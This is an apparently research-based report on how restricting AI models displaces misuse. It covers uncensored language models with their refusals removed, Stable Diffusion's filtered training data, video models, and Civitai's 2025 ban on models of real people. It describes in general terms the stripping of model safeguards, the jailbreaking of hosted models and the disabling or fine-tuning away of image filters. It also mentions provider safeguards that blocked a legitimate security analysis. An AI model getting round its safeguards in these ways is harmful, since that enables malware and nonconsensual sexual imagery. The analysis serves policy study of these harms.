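The 8,164 compressed copies average 2.4 per original, but some models are copied far more than others. One account's 192 originals have about 1,800 copies, more than nine each. The remaining originals average just under two.

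People make these copies because the original may be too large to run on a laptop. They compress it and publish the result, often in several formats for different programs. Each copy is published under the copier's account, so if Hugging Face deletes the original, the copies stay up until somebody finds and deletes them too. Some are on other companies' registries, which Hugging Face doesn't control.

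A model removed from one registry can remain available on another even when nobody objects to the removal, as a recent malware case shows. Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that two days after Düzgün published the results, Hugging Face had disabled all five, but another registry still offered a file identical to one of them. At least four of the five had names advertising them as uncensored, so people looking for such models run some risk of infecting their own computers.

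Users can also copy models deliberately to keep them available despite a ban. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that in 2025, users saved models for generating images of real people ahead of a ban on Civitai and reuploaded them to Hugging Face.

More than a thousand accounts copy uncensored language models, but three of them made 52 percent of the copies. The largest runs a partly automated service that takes requests from the public. 10a Labs therefore argues that acting against a few copiers would affect more of the supply than acting against the many people who make the originals.

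This may be right in the short term, but other people could take over the copying, since much of it is routine conversion. It would also affect many ordinary users, because one of the three accounts has converted more than 26,000 models and only 6 percent of them are uncensored.

A second of the three, which had made 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs says that copies persist elsewhere, but does not say how many of the 936 remained available or how quickly others replaced the rest, so its findings do not show how much the removal achieved.

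Compressed copies probably account for far more downloads than the 10.1 percent reported in Sokhansanj's study, where they made up 47.5 percent of repositories. The account that made the most copies in 10a Labs' data had 21.5 percent of all downloads in Sokhansanj's, more than double the reported total for all compressed models. Sokhansanj inferred compression from uploaders' labels, which are often missing.

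### Applications and ease of installation

10a Labs also searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37 percent, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16 percent each. Another 92 were for sexual role-play or storytelling. About 110 mentioned the messaging service Telegram, where a bot can offer an uncensored model to people who would never install one themselves.

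10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The malicious group includes software designed for hacking, fraud or malware, but also for content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which might include a lot of erotic fiction. Only nine applications were dedicated malware generators. 10a Labs classed none of the applications as harmless, so the ambiguous group probably contains many harmless ones. As with the models, no human checked the labels, so the 25 percent is a rough estimate of what developers intended and doesn't measure how many people used the applications.

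The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, as a registry that lets people install a model with a single command matured. It did not speed up after November 2025, when automated removal of refusals multiplied the number of uncensored models, which suggests that the supply of models did not drive the growth.

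Other figures in the study also point to convenience. The instructions for 43 percent of the applications mention that registry, while 14 percent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Thirty percent of the applications use a single family of uncensored models, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to the registry offering it by default.

It makes sense that the number of models would matter less, because a developer needs only one uncensored model that works and is easy to install. But the timing is weak evidence that the registry caused the growth, because coding assistants also improved quickly in 2025 and made every kind of application easier to write. 10a Labs did not compare these applications with similar ones built on ordinary models, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth was specific to uncensored models.

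If convenience matters this much, small obstacles might be worth having. A registry could require a login to download an uncensored model, or leave such models out of its default list. Each measure would delay a determined person by a few minutes, but it might deter someone who was curious or acting on impulse.

The applications support only part of this argument. Their developers had already decided to use an uncensored model, or at least to offer one, and convenience seems to have influenced which one they chose. Without the convenient option, some would have taken the next easiest uncensored model rather than settle for one that refuses. Small obstacles therefore probably reduce m, the share of blocked attempts that move elsewhere, most among people with little at stake and least among people who expect to make money.

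### A company that sells both kinds of model

Some users pay a company to run an uncensored model for them instead of installing one themselves. This used to be unusual. When Sokhansanj checked a large marketplace for hosted models in October 2025, only one of its 529 models was uncensored.

10a Labs describes a company that sells access to 144 models for text, images, video and audio. They include mainstream models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, along with several that the company advertises as uncensored. One of the uncensored text models costs 20 cents per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so price is little obstacle to using it.

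The company also paid the maker of a popular family of uncensored models to produce a new one, which reportedly refuses 2.2 percent of requests. Other people then published 73 copies of this model on Hugging Face. On GitHub, 77 repositories use the company's service or the commissioned model. At least one of them is an imitation of a chatbot sold to criminals.

On such a service, a customer whom a mainstream model refuses could send the same request to an uncensored one from the same account, so displacement would take almost no effort. The mainstream model's developer might record the refused request but would not see the next one. The service could log both and ban abusers while still selling models that answer nearly everything. 10a Labs does not examine whether the company does this.

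Competition may make these services even cheaper. In October 2026, another company launched a lower-priced version of its "unrestricted" AI, according to Gizmodo (Wright, 2026).

### Hugging Face's policy and how the company enforces it

Hugging Face's rules prohibit content that is designed to gain unauthorised access to computer systems or that attempts to generate malicious code. Under the clauses reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, the company can act on such content immediately, including by removing it or suspending an account. It can decide case by case on material outside the listed categories.

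None of this settles what should happen to a model that will write malware but will also answer any other question, since its maker can reasonably say that it wasn't designed for crime. Hugging Face's earlier approach doesn't settle it either. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) made consent the central value of the company's revised policy, including consent to how people's identities are represented. A moderator can apply that to a sexual image of a real person, but it helps less with a text model that has no particular victim.

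*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) looked at how the company applies the rules. In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on the site had tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. In early October, Hugging Face took down one openly advertised in its name for offensive cyber operations. In November, the same uploader still had other uncensored models on the site, and other uploaders were offering models for the same purpose. The makers of one claimed that in tests it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types).

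Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others. If it based the decision on the model's advertised purpose, an uploader could get around the rule by changing the description without changing the model. But a rule that ignored descriptions would require Hugging Face to test thousands of models or ban all uncensored ones, including those people use for legitimate work.

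Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves. He was more concerned about ready-made versions being available to everyone. This is a reason for Hugging Face to take down altered models even if it misses some, since a model that takes more effort to find will probably reach fewer casual users. But the effect might not last. The developer of a program that automatically removes safeguards told NPR that he was working to keep the program available if sites such as Hugging Face took down the altered models.

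The potential harm also grows as the underlying models improve. Stokel-Walker reports that in September, Anthropic found that one recent open-weight model wrote working attacks on known browser vulnerabilities in 12 percent of attempts. In a separate set of tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed.

### Legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals

Safeguards can also drive legitimate users to other models, most clearly in security work. When Hugging Face's security team investigated a 2026 break-in to the company's systems, it gave the evidence to leading hosted models. The providers' safeguards blocked the analysis because the logs contained malicious commands, according to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*. The team turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI.

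The team used an ordinary version of GLM-5.2 that still had its refusal training, so the case supports running models without a provider's filters more than it supports using uncensored models. Other security work may need uncensored models, because people who test a company's defences sometimes have to write the attack themselves, which a model with refusal training may decline to do. NPR also quotes a researcher who suggests that police could use altered models to simulate terrorist attacks.

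A novelist may want a convincing blackmail letter or a torture scene that a model with refusals might refuse to write. Researchers who study how refusals work need models with and without them, and people who build prompt filters need many examples of harmful text to test their filters on.

Privacy is a good reason to run a model at home, but it doesn't by itself require an uncensored one. A medical question stays just as private with an unmodified open-weight model on the same laptop. Privacy becomes a reason to use an uncensored model when an ordinary one refuses a sensitive question and the user doesn't want to send it to a company that keeps records.

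People disagree about how common these uses are. The developer of the removal program says most demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). The developer has an obvious interest in saying so, and the article gives no figures to support the claim. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risk, partly because nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make one of the removal methods possible, would prefer a compromise that lets users customise a model without removing nearly all its safeguards.

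Loosening refusals only on particular subjects would meet the needs of novelists and perhaps security teams, but it would do nothing about the uncensored models already in circulation.

### Who uses them, and where they came from

Figures for downloads and code can't settle this dispute. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of the models in the study, about as many as one popular Qwen model had received. But one person may download the same model many times, for instance whenever they rent a new machine, while a company may download it once and serve thousands of customers. The search terms also included "roleplay", so some of the downloads may have been of storytelling models that nobody had stripped of refusals.

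The code on GitHub is no better as a measure of use. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like) in total, an average of seven each, so many were probably small personal projects. A successful criminal application might never appear on GitHub, because its owner would have good reason to keep the code private.

The counts also don't show whether anyone came from a stricter service. If refusals and bans were driving people to uncensored models, downloads might jump after a large provider tightened its rules, but neither study tests this. Sokhansanj noticed jumps in the number of uncensored models after new open-weight models were released, and the later surge in 10a Labs' data followed the release of an automated tool. These releases changed what uploaders could make, so the increases reveal little about whether users had been refused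 elsewhere.

The remaining evidence about users is anecdotal. NPR describes people on X who said they had made pornography with altered models, and a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an uncensored one. NPR does not report whether any of them had tried a stricter service first.

Another of NPR's examples comes closer to displacement. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted to use AI for scam calls asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another user recommended a program that removes them automatically. NPR doesn't report whether the person took the advice.

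## Three versions of Stable Diffusion and where makers of explicit images went

Image generators offer a better test of displacement than uncensored language models. Between August 2022 and July 2023, Stability AI released three versions of an open-weight image generator, Stable Diffusion. It removed sexually explicit pictures from the second version's training data. People who wanted to make such pictures could give up, try to repair that version or use another one.

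### A filter that users could switch off

According to the technology news site The Decoder, people could pay to use version 1 of Stable Diffusion online with content filters, or download it for free and run it without restrictions on content. The download included a filter that checked finished images, but anyone could disable it by editing the code (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, *Video Deepfake Abuse*, 2025, revised May 2026).

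The model could make explicit images because Stability AI had trained it on LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images that included many pornographic ones and some child sexual abuse material. Within weeks, other developers released software that could adapt the model to a person's appearance from a few photographs, so the risk of being depicted in explicit images spread from celebrities to almost anyone with pictures online. Schneider and Hagendorff (2024), in *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, tested ten popular Stable Diffusion models and found no refusals or other safety measures in any of them.

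OpenAI had released a comparable model, DALL-E 2, four months before version 1 of Stable Diffusion. It kept the model on its own servers, filtered prompts and images, and could suspend accounts. Researchers later got DALL-E 2 to produce some explicit images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual images of particular people.

### Filtered training data and the complaints about it

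For version 2, released in November 2022, Stability AI ran an automatic detector over the training images and removed those that looked explicit. Microsoft's page for version 2.1 gives the cut-off as 0.1, on a scale where 1 means certainly explicit, and describes it as conservative. With a cut-off that low, the filter probably also removed many harmless pictures, such as people at the beach.

Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, found that the new version made noticeably better pictures but that its changes were controversial. According to Artnet News, the model also no longer made photorealistic images of celebrities or imitated certain artists. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* attributed users' anger to what the company had removed from the data.

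Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, replied that users could put explicit content back by fine-tuning. He added that no critic had explained why a model should include both explicit images and images of children, The Decoder reported. Including both matters because an image model can combine subjects it has learned separately, as *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) explains. A developer who removes only abuse images therefore has not removed the model's ability to make them.

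Stability AI released the third version, SDXL, in July 2023. In the model's technical report, *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) say only that they trained it on an internal dataset. Kamachee and colleagues infer that the company had gone back to training on explicit images after the complaints, but their evidence is mainly that people used SDXL to make such images. Treating SDXL as proof that training data determines use would then be circular, so the comparison between versions 1 and 2 is more reliable.

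### What people published on Civitai

Kamachee and colleagues compared the three versions on Civitai, a site where people publish image models and the pictures they make with them. Most of these models are modified versions of a developer's original model or small add-ons to it. The last column of the table follows from the two before it.

| Version | Explicit search hits | Models tagged explicit | Explicit models per other model | Other models |
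|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | At least 179,345 | 37,075 | 0.49 | About 76,000 |
| Version 2 | 128 | 186 | 0.20 | About 930 |
| SDXL | At least 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 | About 28,000 |

The hits are totals for three search words, so one picture can count up to three times. Civitai also stops counting at 100,000 results per search. SDXL seems to have reached that limit for all three words and version 1 for one of them, so the figures don't show whether people used SDXL or version 1 more for explicit images. Neither problem could explain a gap of more than a thousand to one between version 2 and the others.

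The counts cover all explicit content, including pictures of invented people, so they measure nonconsensual intimate imagery only indirectly. The researchers avoided searching for that imagery because of the ethical and legal risks.

### How much of the gap the filter explains

Version 2's general unpopularity seems to explain only part of why it has so few explicit models. Version 1 has about 81 times as many non-explicit models as version 2, but about 199 times as many explicit ones. If people had published explicit models for version 2 at version 1's rate, it would have roughly 456 alongside its 930 other models. It has 186, about 60 percent fewer.

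Version 2's general unpopularity therefore accounts for most of the gap in models, and something specific to explicit content multiplies the gap by about two and a half. The search hits suggest that this second effect is larger. If they had fallen in proportion to non-explicit models, version 2 would have had about 2,200 hits instead of 128. This comparison is less reliable because it assumes that the number of models reliably indicates the number of pictures.

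The filter may also have caused some of version 2's general unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who said that people abandoned version 2 because it couldn't generate explicit content, and someone who switched for that reason would probably have moved their other projects too. Picture quality seems a weaker explanation. When Podell and colleagues asked people to pick their favourite among images from four models, people chose version 1.5 7.9 percent of the time and version 2.1 6.7 percent of the time. The remaining choices went to two configurations of SDXL.

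But version 2 had also lost the ability to depict celebrities and imitate some artists' styles, and it interpreted prompts differently, so users had to relearn how to write them. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes other than the filter may have contributed.

### Where the users went

The figures show that people rarely used version 2 for explicit images, but not that they made fewer of them overall, because anyone who had downloaded version 1 still had it, and SDXL followed eight months later. In the formula from the first section, version 2 may have blocked most attempts (b close to 1), but nearly all of those could have moved to another version (m close to 1) and done about as much harm there (s close to 1). The harm averted would then be close to zero.

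Showing a real fall would require data on total output over time, and the Civitai counts aren't broken down by date. Kamachee and colleagues cite a rise in reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation, which received 67,000 involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023. These reports include other kinds of exploitation, and the number might have risen even faster without version 2, but the figures don't suggest that version 2 reduced total output.

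People were still using the old models more than three years later. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes 24,105 fake sexual images and videos collected from an anonymous forum between late January and early March 2026. About 56 percent showed people who weren't celebrities. A commercial detector attributed 42.4 percent of the fully generated images to Stable Diffusion models, including SDXL, and 15.3 percent to Flux, a newer open-weight family. The detector may have misidentified some, but the forum data is more direct evidence about nonconsensual imagery than the Civitai counts, because the forum exists largely to exchange sexual images of real people.

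For *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) interviewed 28 people who make sexual content with AI, three of whom disclosed making nonconsensual imagery. One of the 28 had used ChatGPT for stories and poetry, became annoyed with its filters and went looking for communities that make explicit content.

Of the 22 participants who made images, 16 had built their own set-ups, often from open models. Of the 17 who made text, only five had done so, while 14 used ready-made services, often hosted models they had jailbroken. Blocked users may therefore be more likely to stay with a service and get round the block when they want text than when they want images. The study can't show how many people gave up, because it recruited active creators.

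### What fine-tuning can restore

Version 1's filter was separate software, so users could remove it without changing the model. Version 2's training data had been filtered, which users could not undo by removing software. To get explicit images from version 2, they could try different prompts, which later research showed sometimes worked, or collect examples and train the model on them. That training takes time, computing power and some skill, so filtering the training data hinders downloaders more than a removable filter does.

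However, as with uncensored language models, only one person has to do the work and publish the result. The 186 explicit models for version 2 show that some people tried. Many others probably saw little point while version 1 already did what they wanted. If every model had been trained on filtered data, users would have much more reason to make one produce explicit images, so the Civitai comparison is a poor guide to what would happen in that case.

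Creţu and colleagues tested how well such repairs work by training image models on data from which they had filtered pictures of children. They used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse material. Their best automatic detector found 94 percent of the pictures of children, which would leave millions in the largest datasets. The filtered models still had a 95 percent chance of producing a child wearing glasses within 12 prompts. After fine-tuning, one filtered model needed one more prompt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the other needed no extra prompts.

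To imitate a perfect training-data filter, the researchers chose a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. No prompt they tried produced it. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of the character, 87 out of 100 images showed it wearing glasses, as requested. They concluded that filtering gives open-weight models no protection. This seems right for a determined person, who can easily do the extra training, but the experiments didn't measure how many people would bother.

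*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) makes a more hopeful case, citing the finding by O'Brien and colleagues that filtering training data can help a model resist later fine-tuning. But that finding concerns specialist knowledge in language models, and an image model probably needs far fewer examples to relearn what a naked body looks like. Developers can also try to suppress a model's ability to produce explicit images after it has been trained. Kamachee and colleagues describe one such method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on explicit content, although most existing methods are easier to undo.

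### The same pattern in video models

Kamachee and colleagues also examined ten popular families of open-weight video models. They searched for each by name on Reddit, on Civitai and on an archive of Civitai's models, and compared its share of explicit results with its share of other results. They describe four families as disproportionately explicit:

| Family | Reddit search hits: explicit / other | Model search hits on Civitai and archive: explicit / other | Videos on Civitai: explicit / other |
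|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40.1% / 15.8% | 62.0% / 41.2% | 94.1% / 90.6% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 45.5% / 24.0% | 7.8% / 8.8% | No figure |
| HunyuanVideo | 6.0% / 8.7% | 15.9% / 23.7% | 4.9% / 3.3% |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% / 10.9% | 5.9% / 2.5% | 1.0% / 6.1% |

Only Wan, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, has a larger share of explicit content than of ordinary content on all three measures. Each of the other three families does on just one. Wan's difference is small for videos on Civitai, where it also dominates ordinary content, and a footnote in the study gives smaller differences on Reddit for Wan and Stable Video Diffusion than the main results do. Wan's dominance is still well supported, since Cui and colleagues attributed 66.5 percent of the forum's videos to it and 7.3 percent to HunyuanVideo, the next most common.

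Wan is a difficult case for the view that filtering training data prevents misuse. Alibaba wrote in its technical report that it filtered all of the model's training data for inappropriate content. The filter may have been weak, as Kamachee and colleagues suspect. Or users may have restored the model's ability to make explicit content because they had no equally good alternative, whereas users of Stable Diffusion 2 had one. Alibaba gave no details of its filtering and did not reply to the researchers, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

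The other developers disclosed little more. For eight of the ten families, the researchers found nothing about filtering explicit images from the training data. CogVideoX's developers said by email that they had filtered their data and tested for explicit capabilities, but did not explain how. The report on Cosmos described tests for sexual content. No developer reported testing its model after harmful fine-tuning or releasing it in stages to look for misuse. Five licences prohibited nonconsensual imagery. Some developers may have done more than they reported, and the researchers read only English-language documents.

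### Whether one unsafe release makes later safeguards pointless

Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, which holds that once a capable model without safeguards is public, protecting the next one achieves nothing because anyone it frustrates can go back to the old one. They point out that many people who make fake sexual images are teenagers with little technical skill, whom a modest obstacle may stop. They also cite studies in which making pirated material harder to find led some people to switch to legal sources.

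They also argue that early releases shape what follows, because people build tools, guides and communities around the first models available. They cite the training dataset LAION-5B as an example. A researcher reported abuse material in it in December 2023, and its publisher released a cleaned version in August 2024, but models trained on the original are still in common use.

For still images, the argument that it is too late to prevent misuse is fairly strong. Version 1 and SDXL are good enough for making explicit images, and nobody can recall them. Even the add-ons are hard to remove. Cui and colleagues found an archive of explicit models where 63 percent had disappeared from their original site at least once but were still available to download. A developer that filters its next image model avoids adding to the problem but probably can't reduce it much.

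The argument is weaker when a new model can do something older ones can't. People can make videos with older image generators and extra software, but this usually takes longer and gives worse results. Safeguards on the first good open video models could therefore have reduced s, the relative harm of a moved attempt, at least for a while. But all the leading open developers would have needed effective safeguards, because users could have switched to any model without them.

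LAION-5B's lasting influence is a good reason to take care before a first release. But cleaning the dataset later did not change the models already trained on it, which fits the argument that safeguards come too late once a model is public.

The point about teenagers is plausible, but filtered training data affects them only indirectly. A teenager with little skill is more likely to use a ready-made app than to fine-tune a model. The app's builder chooses the model, and can fine-tune a filtered one or keep using an old one. Mink and colleagues similarly expect that removing easy tools will do less to stop people as skilled as their participants. Obstacles aimed at casual users therefore probably work best in the apps and on the sites that distribute models. Closed models need these obstacles too. In late 2025, people used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of others without their consent.

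## Civitai's 2025 ban on models of real people

In May 2025, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person from its site. Researchers had counted such models shortly before, and journalists traced some of them afterwards. Their work offers an unusual chance to see where banned material goes, but less evidence of where the users went.

### How an add-on copies a likeness

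A general image model such as Stable Diffusion can produce a picture of a woman in a red dress, but without further training it often depicts a specific, named woman poorly. Users get around this by training small add-on files on photographs of one person and loading them alongside the general model.

Most add-ons use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. An image model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the numbers in a grid W directly. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin grids, B and A, so that the model calculates with W + BA. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million numbers, while a B of 1,000 by 8 and an A of 8 by 1,000 hold 16,000 in total. Training then sets only 1.6 percent as many numbers, and the resulting file is small enough to share easily.

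The general model still supplies the pose, the setting and any clothing, so an add-on trained only on red-carpet photographs can produce pornography when someone combines it with a model that makes explicit images. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that most of the celebrity add-ons its journalists examined were meant for pornographic image generators.

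Making an add-on takes little effort. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that some creators used as few as 20 photographs and that one tutorial promised results in 15 minutes on a computer with a good graphics card. Celebrities are the easiest targets because so many pictures of them are online, but one model depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

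### Civitai before the ban

Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models on Civitai that their creators had tagged "Celebrity". Users had downloaded them 14,908,183 times since the site opened in November 2022. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) instead used a flag in Civitai's data for models of real people. In January 2025, 33,804 of the site's 221,304 add-ons, or 15 percent, had this flag. The two totals are similar, so the scale is fairly certain.

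Hawkins and colleagues checked the more popular Stable Diffusion and Flux models by hand and found 1,884 models of real people on Civitai but 197 on Hugging Face. They set different popularity thresholds for the two sites, but that probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

Civitai attracted these models partly because it was built for making pictures, whereas Hugging Face hosts AI models of every kind. Users could browse by tag, see which models were popular and vote for the ones they wanted in its online generators. Creators could earn tips and a place on a leaderboard for celebrity models. Users could also offer to pay for content they couldn't make themselves. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, examined 4,847 of these paid requests from October 2023 to January 2025 and found that 323 were for content depicting a real person,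 including 289 for content depicting a woman.

It is unclear how many of the models people used to make sexual images. Before the ban, Civitai prohibited explicit pictures of real people but allowed models that could make them. About 15 percent of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy" and well under 1 percent "nude", but creators had good reason to avoid such tags. Of the models that Hawkins and colleagues checked by hand, 96 percent depicted women.

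### Pressure from payment companies

In April 2025, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual content. It also stopped creators from earning money with content that depicted real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced a full ban on such content, whether it showed celebrities or private individuals and whether it was harmless or suggestive. Uploaders would keep access to their own files for "a short period of time".

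The notice was short because Civitai was negotiating with new payment companies, which required it to finish the removal that week. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also cited new AI rules in the United States and Europe. The payment companies were probably the more immediate cause. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law that month, makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate imagery, including AI-made images, but it doesn't ban the models that produce such images, and it gave platforms another year to set up the removal process it requires.

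404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that a rival site also "temporarily" restricted pornography and celebrity models and gave the same reason. Payment companies can evidently change a site's rules within days, which few regulators can do. But their influence depends on the site needing to take payments, so an archive that sells nothing can ignore them. Hugging Face, a company worth several billion dollars, probably earns little from celebrity models.

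They are also imprecise. Civitai had to remove all depictions of real people, including at least two models of Vladimir Putin that someone might have wanted for satire. Nobody outside the negotiations had a say in what the ban covered.

### The archive

Users had started saving models before Civitai announced the ban, because earlier changes had led them to expect it. 404 Media found a chat group with hundreds of members who downloaded models from Civitai and reuploaded them to Hugging Face, some using batch software. They gave the models uninformative names, so a search on Hugging Face for a celebrity would not find them, and built a separate website to index them.

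Wagner and Cetinic had a list of at least 50,000 models that Civitai deleted after the ban, well above their January count of 33,804. Creators were adding about 2,400 celebrity models a month in late 2024, which would explain much of the difference, and the rest may have been models without the flag. A 404 Media reporter compared the list with the archive's index and found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face.

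The archive also copied many other kinds of model. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) collected 23,947 models from eight sites, all advertised for uses that the sites prohibit or restrict, and three quarters of them sexual. Of the models dated April 2025, 62 percent were on the archive, and most of these were dated 24 April, the day after Civitai first tightened its rules. Wang and colleagues call this a migration and suggest that the new policy may have influenced where developers published.

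But the archive copies all its listings from other sites, so a surge on a single day looks more like a bulk import than thousands of developers deciding to leave. Wang and colleagues also found that the number of new models of these kinds on Civitai barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May. Few of the models in their data depicted real people, so the figures are of little use for judging the later ban, but they suggest that many developers kept publishing on Civitai while others copied their work elsewhere.

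### Why a tenth of the files is not a tenth of the users

The reporter found about a tenth of the deleted models, but this does not show what share of users moved, because one person with the right software can reupload thousands of files and thousands of people can download each one.

The number of downloads matters more than the number of files, and downloads were concentrated in a few models. From Hawkins and colleagues' figures, the 100 most popular celebrity models made up 0.3 percent of the models but had about 1.43 million downloads, 9.6 percent of the total. The archivists' 5,000 files could meet much more than a tenth of the demand if they saved the most popular models first, but the share could be lower if they saved whatever was easiest to get. 404 Media did not report how often people downloaded those files before or after the ban.

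The share that survived could also be higher than a tenth, because the reporter checked only one archive, in July 2025, while its members were still adding to it. Other copies circulated elsewhere. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) studied discussions on 4chan, an anonymous forum, between June and November 2025. Guides that users shared there led to 156 add-ons depicting 141 female celebrities, all available without Civitai or Hugging Face. People had downloaded the celebrity models nearly 15 million times, so many more copies must be on private computers, where their owners can still use them despite the ban.

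Users with the skill and hardware can also train a replacement for a missing add-on. For these users, m (the share of blocked attempts that move elsewhere) and s (the relative harm of a moved attempt) could therefore both be close to 1, even if most of the deleted files never reappeared.

### What casual users lost

Before the ban, a curious person could find a celebrity's model on Civitai, judge its popularity by its download count and, if it was available in the online generators, make pictures without installing anything. Afterwards, they had to learn that the archive existed, download a file and run it on their own computer. Cui and colleagues say SDXL needs 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers have but basic laptops and phones don't.

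These obstacles are modest, and Transformer's journalists easily found the models once they knew about the archive. The obstacles probably matter most to people acting on impulse, who may never hear of the archive.

Asking someone else to make an image is a poor substitute for making it oneself. Medeiros and colleagues counted 17,702 requests for images on 4chan and found that only 62 (0.4 percent) received one in reply. Their software analyzed only text and sometimes missed relevant posts, so the true rate may be higher, but most people who asked seem to have received no image.

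Some of them learned to do it themselves. Of the 172 named users who posted such images, 71 had first appeared in another role, usually just chatting, and 40 of those 71 had been in contact with someone who gave instructions. More than 95 percent of posts were anonymous, so the named users are a small and perhaps unusually committed group. Still, their histories suggest that a casual user who finds the right forum can become skilled.

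The ban made the least difference to people who wanted pictures of someone they knew. Civitai had few models of classmates or colleagues, and newer editing tools and undressing apps need only one photograph. Cui and colleagues found signs of this difference between celebrities and other people in their forum data from early 2026. SDXL, the base model for many celebrity add-ons, was used for 36 percent of the fully generated images of celebrities but only 18 percent of those of other people.

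### How Hugging Face responded

The models were still on Hugging Face more than a week after 404 Media reported on them. Transformer then sent Hugging Face a list of their addresses, and by 24 July 2025, two months after the ban, the company had removed some of the models. It had not banned the few users who had uploaded much of the material, and Transformer quickly found more models from the same accounts. A Hugging Face spokesperson said the team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and encouraged people to report it.

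One of the models that journalists found on Hugging Face had been there for almost five months, so its upload predated Civitai's ban and was not a result of it.

Hugging Face's rules may have contributed to the delay, because people read them differently. 404 Media noted that the rules explicitly forbade sexual content made without consent, but not models that recreate a real person's likeness. Hawkins and colleagues quoted a broader clause against content published without the consent of the people it represents, and concluded that all the models of real people they found on Hugging Face probably broke it. Under the narrower reading, a moderator needs evidence that a model is meant for sexual content, which an uninformative name hides. The broader reading would let Hugging Face delete a model as soon as someone identified the person it depicts.

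The archive still relied on Hugging Face for storage in 2026. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of its files to 942 repositories, four fifths of which had no description or an empty one. The repositories belonged to only 424 accounts. As with uncensored language models, this concentration might make bans on a few accounts effective, but the archivists also keep spare copies, and two of the repositories held the same 9,982 files.

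Hugging Face also seems to have kept its moderation of image tools light. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that a European watchdog found in July 2026 that seven of the nine top tools there would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt.

### What remained on Civitai

In *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), the Oxford Internet Institute welcomed the ban and expected Civitai to remove all of the roughly 35,000 models in the study by Hawkins and colleagues. The deletion of at least 50,000 models suggests that Civitai removed most of them.

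Civitai was less thorough with paid requests. It had prohibited requests for real people in August 2024, nine months before the wider ban, but users continued to post them. In their 2026 paper, Ghosh and colleagues reported that both explicit and non-explicit requests were still on the site. They did not say how many there were, or whether they were new or old ones that nobody had deleted. Civitai had also applied its earlier safeguards unevenly. A notice that only non-sexual images were allowed appeared on 86 percent of the non-explicit requests for real people but only 58 percent of the explicit ones.

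There is no comparable count of how many models of real people remained. Wang and colleagues found 935 across all eight sites by May 2026, far fewer than Civitai's earlier total, but they searched for words drawn from the sites' policies and would probably have missed a model named only after an actress.

### Whether use fell

None of these studies measured downloads or images of real people before and after the ban. The closest evidence comes from forum posts.

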